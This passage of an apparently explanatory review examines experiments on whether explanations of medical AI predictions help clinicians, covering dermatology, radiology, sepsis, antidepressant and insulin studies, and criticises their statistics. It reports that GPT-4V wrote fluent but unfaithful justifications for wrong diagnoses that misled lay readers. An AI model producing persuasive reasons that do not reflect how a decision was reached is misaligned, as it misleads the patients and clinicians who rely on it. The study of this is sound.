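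Nicolson and colleagues calculated these p-values as if each stage had involved different people. A paired comparison, which looks at each clinician's change, is more suitable. Between stages 2 and 3, the ten clinicians improved by an average of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. This result is compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or a small harm.

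With ten clinicians who vary this much, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 4.3 days or more. An 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-day improvement would require about 80 clinicians. Everyone also saw the explanations last, after two rounds of practice, so practice could account for some or all of the 1.4 days.

Six clinicians improved when they saw the explanations and four got worse. The largest improvement was 7.1 days, for two clinicians, and the largest worsening was 4.6 days. Some of this variation is noise, since two clinicians whose estimates all fell within the model's range in both stages still changed by −1.1 and +0.4 days.

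Other changes seem to have come from following the model more or less closely. One of the two clinicians who improved by 7.1 days agreed with the model on 49% of images in stage 2 and 98% in stage 3. A clinician whose error rose by 4.4 days wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions. Here the explanations did harm by putting the clinician off a model that was usually more accurate. But the other clinician who improved by 7.1 days agreed with the model about as often in both stages, so changes in agreement cannot explain every improvement.

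Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used these characteristics to decide who should see the explanations.

### Measuring how far a clinician moves

Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

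Suppose a sonographer first estimates 30 weeks, the model estimates 26, and the sonographer settles on 27. The weight of advice is (27 − 30)/(26 − 30), or 0.75. A value of 0 means the clinician kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the model's. A negative value means they moved away from the model's estimate, and a value above 1 means they moved past it. The GP who moved from 0.40 to 0.60 after seeing a predicted risk of 0.80 had a weight of advice of 0.5.

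The formula becomes erratic when the sonographer's first estimate is close to the model's. If the sonographer first estimates 30 weeks, the model predicts 29.9 and the sonographer then changes to 30.5, the result is −5. Nicolson and colleagues therefore left out cases in which these two estimates were within a week of each other.

The average weight was 0.65 with the prediction alone and 0.71 with the explanation, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.58). If the clinicians' errors and the model's errors were independent, and neither tended to guess too high or too low, the best fixed weight would be

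$$w = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_m^2},$$

where $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_m$ are the typical sizes of the clinicians' and the model's errors. Using 23.5 and 9.4 days gives a weight of 0.86. If some images are hard for both, the best weight is higher still. So these clinicians probably relied on the model too little, and an explanation could have helped them just by persuading them to follow it more. With a model less accurate than the clinicians, the same persuasion would do harm.

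The researchers also checked whether clinicians relied on the model appropriately for each image, based on whether its prediction was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate. Reliance was appropriate on 65.8% of images with the prediction alone and 69.2% with the explanation (p = 0.3). The explanation had no detectable effect on clinicians' ability to tell when the model was more accurate than they were.

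Sonographers normally measure the fetal head instead of judging the fetus's age by eye, so none of the ten was an expert at this task. Clinicians with more relevant experience might respond differently.

### Four formats in dermatology

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. In the first experiment, 623 lay people decided whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. In the second, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, and the photographs covered a much wider range of skin diseases.

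Each participant judged 12 images. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of four formats:

- The prediction with the model's confidence in it, and no other explanation.
- A Grad-CAM heat map over the photograph.
- Three similar images with the same diagnosis as the prediction.
- A short text by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

All four groups saw a prediction, so the experiments can compare having an explanation with having the prediction alone. Random assignment also avoids the practice effect in the gestational-age study. The table gives the preprint's results as percentage-point changes in accuracy from the participants' unaided answers. In the "top three" results, a physician is correct if any of the three diagnoses was right.

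| Format | Lay people, overall | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, first diagnosis | Physicians, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Language-model text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Lay people gained most from the text overall, but it also misled them most when the model was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, the text added 4.8 points when the model was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a model with accuracy $a$, the net benefit of the text would be

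$$4.8a - 6.5(1-a),$$

which is positive only when $a$ is above about 0.58. The researchers had chosen the images so that the model was right on 10 of every 12, and at that rate the text comes out 2.9 points ahead. With a worse model, the same text would have done harm. The overall advantage of 2.9 points was not significant, but the text did significantly widen the gap between results with right and wrong predictions (p = 0.032).

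For physicians, the order of the formats was nearly the reverse. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. This is true of the first diagnosis, but the evidence is weak. The text explanation's disadvantage of 8.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −20.7 to +4.4, and physicians who saw the heat map gained most when all three diagnoses counted. It is safer to conclude that no explanation clearly improved on the prediction alone.

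The physicians also saw predictions that were correct more often than the model's usual ones. The model's balanced accuracy on the four main diseases, which weights each disease equally, was 48%, but the researchers selected images so that about 79% of the predictions were correct. Physicians would probably have gained less from the model at its usual accuracy.

GPT-4V received the photograph and a separate model's diagnosis, and had to give reasons for that diagnosis. It had no access to how the diagnostic model had reached it, so the text was not an explanation of that model in the sense used so far. The text was designed to be plausible, but nothing ensured that it was faithful. When the diagnostic model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's features in terms of the warning signs for melanoma.

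Xu and colleagues report that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with the text than without AI (correlation 0.49 versus 0.08, p = 0.018). This comparison again includes the effect of the prediction. In a separate analysis of wrong predictions, however, confidence matched accuracy better with the text than with the other formats (p = 0.010), which is some evidence that the text itself helped.

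### Did physicians resist wrong advice, or have little to lose?

When the model was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise. But this is a floor effect, because only 11.5% of the physicians' first diagnoses were correct without AI, which left wrong advice little room to lower their accuracy.

About half the physicians (76) answered before they saw the AI, and each saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, or about 190 in all. If 11.5% of their unaided answers on these images were correct, wrong advice could have changed only about 22 correct diagnoses, or five or six per format. Lay people were right 69.7% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could have changed a much larger share of their answers from right to wrong.

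Accuracy also misses much of the harm from wrong advice when a task has many possible answers. Suppose the photograph shows Lyme disease. A physician first types "psoriasis", then sees the model's wrong suggestion of atopic dermatitis and adopts it. The physician has followed bad advice, but both answers score zero. Lay people had only two options, so their score fell whenever wrong advice changed a correct answer. Counting how often physicians adopted the model's wrong diagnosis would be a better test for them.

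Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of training from that of the task. They called participants "deferential" if they never gave a correct final answer on an image where the model was wrong. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). It was also higher among participants who knew less about skin disease.

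This comparison removes the difference in tasks but not the floor effect, because the definition of "deferential" depends on accuracy as well as deference. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of getting every such image wrong, and so of being classed as "deferential". For a student who also ignored the AI and was right 8% of the time, the chance would be about 81%. That difference would match the observed one even if both groups ignored the AI. Real deference may still explain part of the gap, but this measure cannot show how much.

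The same objection applies to the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI. People who know less are more likely to meet the definition of deferential, regardless of how they use the advice.

Expertise probably still offers some protection, because a physician can check a stated reason against medical knowledge. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, reports that the effect of persuasive text falls sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

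### Who should go first?

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Half gave their own answer before seeing it. The other half saw it from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the output hidden.

Seeing the AI first made no detectable difference to final accuracy. For physicians, the estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other. Seeing the AI first did raise the share of deferential participants in most groups. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, for those shown the language-model text, but each group had only about 19 physicians, so this is a difference of three or four people. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points and was not significant.

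Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence for letting the clinician go first, which is too strong. Another reason to prefer that order is that it records what the clinician thought before the model could influence them, which is needed to calculate the weight of advice. It takes a little more time for each patient.

### Experiments in which explanations did help

Some studies found that clinicians did better with a prediction and an explanation than with the prediction alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 51 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 77.8% with the prediction alone and 81.0% when they also saw the explanation (p = 0.018). A smaller group, who used a dedicated eye-tracking device, improved from 84.0% to 86.3%. The dermatologists' experience made no clear difference to how much they improved.

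*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), an earlier experiment with 116 clinicians, used text to name the signs of melanoma and outlines to show where they were. The model diagnoses melanoma when it detects at least two such signs, so the named signs contribute to its diagnosis. The explanations did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy more than the prediction alone. The two results are compatible if the true benefit is a few percentage points, which one study might detect and another miss.

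Experience may matter more on chest X-rays. Gaube and colleagues (2023) gave physicians diagnostic advice with or without marks showing the relevant area of the X-ray. According to Nicolson and colleagues, experts at the task did not improve significantly with the marks, but non-experts could benefit. All the advice was correct, so the experiment cannot show whether the marks would also have made non-experts more likely to follow wrong advice.

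*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024), a trial in *Radiology*, gave 220 physicians both correct and wrong advice. It randomly assigned them to local explanations, which mark areas of the patient's own X-ray, or global ones, which show a typical example of the diagnosis. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. The trial shows that the type of explanation matters, but not that either type is better than none, because every physician received an explanation.

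*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with a diagnosis alone. Radiologists made 2,020 assessments of patient cases with no AI, a language model's diagnosis alone, a list of alternative diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy with the reasoning was 7.2% higher than with the diagnosis alone (p = 0.040) and 9.7% higher than with the list (p = 0.004), so the list did no better than the diagnosis alone.

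This is the best evidence here that written reasons can help specialists, though a p-value of 0.040 is not strong evidence when a study makes several comparisons. The benefit may also have come from the medical content of the reasoning, which radiologists could check against the images without knowing how the language model had reached its answer. The dermatology text also gave reasons but did not produce the same benefit, so the difference may be due to the readers' expertise, the quality of the text or the task.

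### Why a review counts most studies as positive

Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of models for medical images. They classified the effect on decisions as positive in 23 (68%) of the 34 studies that measured it, mixed in six, absent in four and negative in one. This seems to contradict the experiments that found little or no added benefit.

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline. The review accepts "no XAI or no AI" (XAI means explainable AI), so it counts the neurosurgery study as positive even though the heat map added no significant benefit to the prediction. By the same rule, the gestational-age study would be positive, because the error fell from 23.5 to 14.3 days. The 68% figure is therefore of little use for estimating what a hospital would lose by showing predictions without explanations.

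The quality of the studies is a second reason for caution. Ud Din and colleagues rate only eight of the 51 at low risk of bias, and about two-thirds of all the studies had ten or fewer clinicians. Counting positive results also gives a study of six clinicians the same weight as one of 60.

Three of the eight low-risk studies are most relevant to diagnosis, and none found a benefit from the explanation itself. One is the neurosurgery study. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately with more detailed explanations than with the simplest AI output. In the third, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays during routine care and did not change their diagnoses. That study did not test predictions alone, so it cannot show whether the heat maps were the reason. The other five low-risk studies mainly examined whether people understood, liked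 or trusted the explanations.

Examples did not significantly improve on the prediction alone in the gestational-age study, nor did similar images in the dermatology experiments. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that explanations based on examples or medical concepts work better than heat maps, which is reasonable because a clinician can compare two cases or check for a named sign. But the strongest study they cite for examples tested people without medical expertise and compared formats mainly on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

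### What carries over to graph explanations

Studies of graph-based explanations need a group that sees only the prediction, just as image studies do. If a hospital compared GPs who had the hip-replacement model and its explanation subgraph with GPs who had neither, an accurate prediction could make even a useless subgraph look valuable. The TxGNN pilot included a prediction-only group, and its gain of 25 percentage points, though uncertain, is far larger than any added benefit in the image studies.

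The warning about persuasive text probably applies to graph-based explanations too, since a language model can just as easily turn an explanation subgraph into a fluent paragraph. The dermatology results suggest that patients and inexperienced staff would be most at risk.

The size of the benefit may not carry over to patient graphs, which help clinicians in a different way. A dermatologist can already see the whole photograph, so a heat map only redirects attention. A GP with ten minutes cannot read 20 years of records, and a subgraph might show a relevant diagnosis that the GP didn't know about. This could make graph explanations more useful than heat maps. But a GP has no way to see whether the link between two visits is as important as its score implies, whereas a dermatologist can check at a glance whether a highlighted border is irregular.

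Decisions about future risk are also harder to mark as right or wrong. A biopsy can settle whether a mole is melanoma, but a patient with a true risk of 0.80 still has a one in five chance of not having the operation. Researchers can use the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for an operation, 0 for none), where lower is better. Averaged over many patients with a true risk of 0.80, an estimate of 0.40 would score 0.32, 0.60 would score 0.20 and 0.80 would score 0.16. If the prediction moved a GP's estimate from 0.40 to 0.60, the score would improve by 0.12, and the explanation could improve it by at most another 0.04.

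A trial of the hip model could randomly assign GPs to see the prediction alone, the prediction with its explanation subgraph, or the prediction with a subgraph of the same size chosen at random from the patient's record. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the explainer adds anything beyond showing part of the patient's history.

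## Do explanations help clinicians notice that the model is wrong?

Explanations could be worth showing for safety even if they don't improve the average decision. A model that is usually right will sometimes be badly wrong, and a clinician who sees a bad reason for a prediction might reject it. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

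If the model relies on blood pressure review, as in one version of the invented case, the GP should see the highlighted hypertension and statin and discount the prediction. Five things have to go right:

1. The explanation is faithful.
2. The fault is visible in the explanation.
3. The GP looks at it.
4. The GP understands it, which includes recognising that the highlighted items are a poor reason for the prediction.
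5. The GP acts on it and gives the prediction less weight.

If each of the five conditions held 80% of the time when the earlier ones did, explanations would stop only about a third of the wrong predictions (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Some faults are easy to see. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care that used a visit from a priest as a strong sign of imminent death. The model could go wrong if visiting patterns changed. Researchers found this fault, like the asthma rule, by examining the model itself, but a clinician at the bedside sees the explanation for one patient. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* warns that the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap. If osteoarthritis tops the list for patients who go on to have surgery and for those who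 don't, the explanation of a wrong prediction looks just like the explanation of a correct one.

Researchers have tested the argument with images, written cases and simulated patients. None of the experiments below used a patient graph.

### How strongly wrong advice pulls

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions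 because they also include the help from right ones.

A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as a model may not have been influenced by it, because both can make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested software that produced a diagnosis in every consultation but showed it to only some physicians. When the software was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched the software's in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) where the physician could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) where the physician could not. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09). A study that counts how often clinicians give the model's wrong answer therefore needs a comparison group that never sees that answer.

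### Models biased on purpose

The largest direct test of the safety argument is a trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023). In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and looked at their chest X-rays. They then judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

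Clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI to set a baseline. In the next six, they saw a model's score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis. Three of these cases used a standard model and three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The clinicians did not know which was which. According to the registry record reproduced by Syfrah, one biased model always predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, another always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and a third always predicted COPD when the X-ray had been through a particular image filter.

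The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations were Grad-CAM heat maps shown on the X-ray whenever a score exceeded 50. Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives changes from baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction alone (231 clinicians) | Prediction and explanation (226 clinicians) |
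|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The fall of 11.3 points, to 61.7%, was among clinicians who saw no explanation. Among those who saw one, the fall was still 9.1 points. The difference of 2.3 points (the figures are rounded) was not significant, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2.

Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. The evidence for this is less certain than they suggest, because the confidence interval includes a gain of 7.2 points, which would have reversed more than half of the drop in accuracy. But the best estimate is that the heat maps recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy, far too little to be a safeguard.

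The averages also understate how much the biased predictions misled clinicians, because they cover all three diagnoses and each biased model was biased about only one. If accuracy on the other two stayed at the baseline, accuracy on the biased one fell by about 34 points without explanations and 27 with them. The Hospitalist reports that the fall without explanations was mainly in specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This is consistent with the models repeatedly predicting diseases the patients did not have.

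The result is surprising because the researchers had tried to make the faults obvious. For the pneumonia model, they used a network trained to predict age, and its heat map highlighted the collar bones, ribs and spine instead of the lungs. The heart failure model's map highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the faults and stop relying on the predictions.

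The argument may have failed at the fourth condition, understanding. A heat map marks places, so to spot the age bias a clinician had to connect the highlighted bones to bone density, and then infer that the model was using the patient's age. The COPD bias was probably even harder to spot, because a filter changes the whole X-ray and leaves no single region to highlight. The trial can't show whether clinicians misread the maps, ignored them, or noticed the fault and followed the prediction anyway. It was also an online survey, and the participants' median age was 34.

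An explanation subgraph might make some of these faults easier to notice than a heat map does, and others harder. It could identify hypertension by name, whereas a heat map can only highlight a region. But if the subgraph left out node features, it would not reveal that the model relied on age.

### Rejecting dangerous doses without studying the reasons

Clinicians can be good at rejecting bad advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. In each of six sepsis cases, the physician examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a recommended dose and four explanations, and the physician could revise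 the doses.

The researchers had invented the recommendations. Four were safe and two were unsafe, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion, while the 29% does not.

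Nineteen of the physicians had usable recordings from eye-tracking glasses. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted their fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe (p = 0.002). They fixated on the explanations 94 and 75 times, which was not a significant difference. They also did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often when the recommendation was unsafe.

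So physicians seem to have recognised the unsafe doses from the doses themselves. They had just examined the patient and chosen their own dose, and the unsafe recommendations were deliberately extreme. A GP has no such advantage with a predicted risk of 0.80, which is not obviously wrong in the way an extreme dose is.

The eye-tracking result is weaker than it first appears. Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all the extra attention to the recommendation, but the four explanations together account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations (29%) if the counts of 94 and 75 are averages per explanation, as they seem to be. The researchers also acknowledge that they had too few physicians to detect a difference.

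They also acknowledge a flaw in the design. Each case had the same four explanations whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so the explanations contained no sign of the error. The study can show whether physicians turn to explanations when they are suspicious, but not whether a visibly bad explanation would have helped them.

Physicians can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured how far physicians moved their own doses towards the recommended ones and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. This may be noise because there were so few unsafe cases, but a study that recorded only whether physicians stopped the machine would not have measured this influence at all.

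### Wrong antidepressants with reasons attached

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had scored every drug for every patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. Each clinician saw five cases without AI and 12 with an AI recommendation, which was right in eight cases and wrong in four. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

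Each recommendation came with one of four displays. The feature display highlighted four items in the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. The heuristic display gave prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. The placebo display stated only that the recommendation was "based on patients' ICD-9 codes" (diagnosis codes), which gave the clinician almost no information. The fourth display had no explanation.

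| Display | Average score, recommendation right | Average score, recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristics | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The clinicians' average score was 0.357 without AI, 0.298 with wrong recommendations and no explanation, and 0.262 with wrong recommendations and the feature display. Most of the drop from 0.357 to 0.262 came from the wrong recommendations themselves, and the further drop with the feature display was not significant. The claim that the explanations did harm usually rests on the total drop, which was significant (p = 0.004). The study is good evidence that explanations failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice, but weak evidence that they lowered scores further.

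The heuristic display had the best score when the recommendation was wrong. This could be chance, but it makes sense, because a clinician can check a prescribing rule against the patient. A list of features from the patient's history is true whether or not the drug suits the patient, so checking it doesn't show whether the recommendation is wrong.

The AI's recommendations also had little influence on these clinicians, who averaged 0.356 with AI but would have scored 0.667 by accepting every recommendation. Because they mostly ignored the advice, explanations of it had little chance to help or harm their decisions.

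### What a scrambled explanation reveals

In an experiment with a faulty-explanation arm, researchers give some clinicians deliberately scrambled explanations. Suppose clinicians follow 60% of a model's predictions without explanations and 75% with real ones. If they also follow 75% with scrambled explanations, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. If they follow only 50% with scrambled explanations, the content matters to them. A finding of no difference between real and scrambled explanations is informative only if the study was large enough to detect one.

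Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment that Shafti and colleagues ran with people who were not clinicians. Advice influenced the participants more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no apparent difference.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested this with eight doctors and a model that recommends insulin doses from hospital records. In the main study of 40 cases, the doctors' average error was 1.14 units unaided, 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. In ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanation with a faulty one. They shuffled the features and their contributions, so that a feature might appear with another feature's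 contribution, and experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations made clinical sense by accident.

The benefit of the explanations then shrank and in some cases reversed, most clearly for doctors with one to three years of experience. These doctors evidently read the explanations at least some of the time. The evidence is thin, with only four junior doctors and ten cases, and the measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence. A doctor who sensibly became less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation could therefore score lower.

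The experiment also does not test the safety argument, because the recommended doses came from the same model as before and were mostly good. Scrambled reasons could therefore put doctors off good advice, but the study does not show whether a bad reason would alert them to a bad dose. In the *JAMA* trial, by contrast, the model was at fault, and clinicians could have noticed this from the heat maps.

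Experts reviewed early versions of He and colleagues' real explanations, and the developers then added constraints that pushed the explanations towards medical knowledge. In one example, the explanation showed that a patient's glucose and insulin readings together lowered the recommended dose, which contradicts medical knowledge. A constraint changed the reported effect to a positive one. If the model really had used those readings the wrong way, the constraint would have hidden a fault that a doctor needs to see.

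### When a bad explanation does give the model away

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) varied both the quality of the explanation and the correctness of the prediction. In the experiment, 85 doctors and medical students each saw 80 chest X-rays with predictions from a model that was right 70% of the time. Each prediction came with a heat map, a short text, both or neither. Three radiologists had rated how clinically correct each explanation was, which is separate from whether it was faithful. A text can describe the X-ray accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis.

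| | Explanation less correct | Explanation more correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction wrong** | Can reveal the error | Can mislead |
| **Prediction right** | Can confuse | Can convince |

Heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points in the "mislead" and "confuse" cases combined. In the other two types of case, a heat map with text raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. Across all cases, the gains and losses cancelled out, and no format was significantly better than another.

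When the model was wrong, participants were least accurate with text explanations, scoring 6.2 points lower than with heat maps and 7.3 points lower than with both together. This agrees with the dermatology results for lay people. Yet participants ranked the text model first on average and thought the heat-map model was less accurate, although the underlying classifier was the same.

The safety argument therefore depends on explanations looking worse when the prediction is wrong. But clinicians also reject correct predictions when the explanations look odd. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 patients. If explanations lead a GP to reject three of the ten wrong predictions and six of the 90 correct ones, the GP has rejected twice as many correct predictions as wrong ones.

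### Why the reviews find both effects

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered clinicians' trust in two studies and made clinicians more likely to accept the advice in three.

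The two hopeful studies, on suicide prevention and the diagnosis of COVID-19, reported lower trust in the system, while the three discouraging studies measured performance. Lower trust may lead a clinician to reject the advice, as Jackson and colleagues suggest, but the sepsis physicians could refuse a recommendation and still move closer to it. Two of the discouraging studies are weak evidence that explanations lowered performance. In the antidepressant study, the drop caused by the explanation itself was not significant, and the chest X-ray trial by Prinster and colleagues had no group without explanations.

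*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), another review, cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. The review also lists that study among three in which clinicians sometimes relied too much on the AI, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

Two studies in Jackson and colleagues' review also found differences by expertise. Experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice, and in one of the studies, explanations of uncertain predictions helped experts but not non-experts. An expert can supply the knowledge that the fourth condition requires. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. Only one followed clinicians over time, so there is little evidence on whether they learn to spot a model's typical faults with practice.

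Researchers could test the safety argument on a patient graph by planting a meaningless administrative code in the hip-replacement model's training data, as in the earlier test of explainers. They would then select low-risk patients for whom the code raises the prediction and the explainer highlights the code, which would meet the first two conditions. GPs would see the prediction alone, with the true explanation, or with a scrambled one. If GPs who saw the highlighted code shifted their risk estimates towards the inflated prediction as much as the others did, the problem would be how GPs read or used the explanation, and a better explainer would not fix it.

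## Do explanations change how much clinicians trust a model?

An explanation that seldom exposes a model's mistakes can still make clinicians happier to use the model. Studies often report this as a benefit, but whether it is one depends on how often the model is right. Suppose an explanation raises the share of predictions a GP accepts from 60% to 80%, for correct and wrong predictions alike. If the model is right for 90 of every 100 patients, the GP accepts 18 more correct predictions and two more wrong ones. If it is right for only 40, the GP accepts eight more correct predictions and 12 more wrong ones. A trust questionnaire could show the same increase in trust in both cases.

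### How researchers measure trust

| Method | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Agreement with statements such as "This system is trustworthy" | People may act differently from how they answer |
| Acceptance of advice | Whether, or how far, a decision moves towards the model's output | Acceptance of wrong advice counts as a success |
| Interview | Clinicians' reasons, worries and wishes | People may not know what influences them |

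Only the questionnaire and the interview are about trust, because acceptance is a form of reliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* notes that clinicians' reliance may change even when their self-reported confidence does not.

The wording of a questionnaire also matters. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians three types of explanation for a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients. After each one, participants rated how much they agreed that it had increased their trust in the model. All three types scored positively, and feature attributions scored highest. But nobody rated the model without an explanation for the same patient, so the study has only participants' own estimates of how the explanations changed their trust. Participants also had little reason to distrust the model,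 because it had flagged all five patients as high-risk and an expert had checked that they looked high-risk.

### SHAP with and without clinical text

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, measured clinicians' acceptance of a system's advice as well as their opinions. In the study, 63 surgeons and physicians with experience of prescribing blood products before surgery made decisions about written cases before and after seeing the advice. The system gave a result only, a result with SHAP scores, or a result with SHAP scores and a clinical explanation. Participants saw six cases in each format.

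Clinicians accepted the advice most when it included the clinical explanation. Acceptance also correlated with their ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability. None of these outcomes depends on whether the advice was right, so the comparison shows which format was most persuasive but can't show which led to the best decisions.

The clinical text may have worked as an argument for the advice rather than as an explanation of the model. Suppose a system recommends two units of blood because surgeons at that hospital usually order two, but the accompanying text cites the patient's low haemoglobin. That is a real medical reason to order blood, and a surgeon could check it against the record, but the explanation would still be unfaithful because the system based its recommendation on the surgeons' usual orders.

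Researchers could separate the effect of the medical argument from that of trust in the model by giving some clinicians the same recommendation and text under a colleague's name, with no mention of a model. If these clinicians shifted toward the recommendation just as much, the argument would be enough to account for the change. Good medical arguments are useful, but a developer can usually find a convincing one for wrong advice too.

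Part of the advantage may come from using words. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with another attribution method, Occlusion-1, among medical students and members of the public. Participants reported that they trusted Occlusion-1 more and understood it better. Most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for format, which suggests that participants had mainly preferred text to charts.

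### A cancer tool with two planted mistakes

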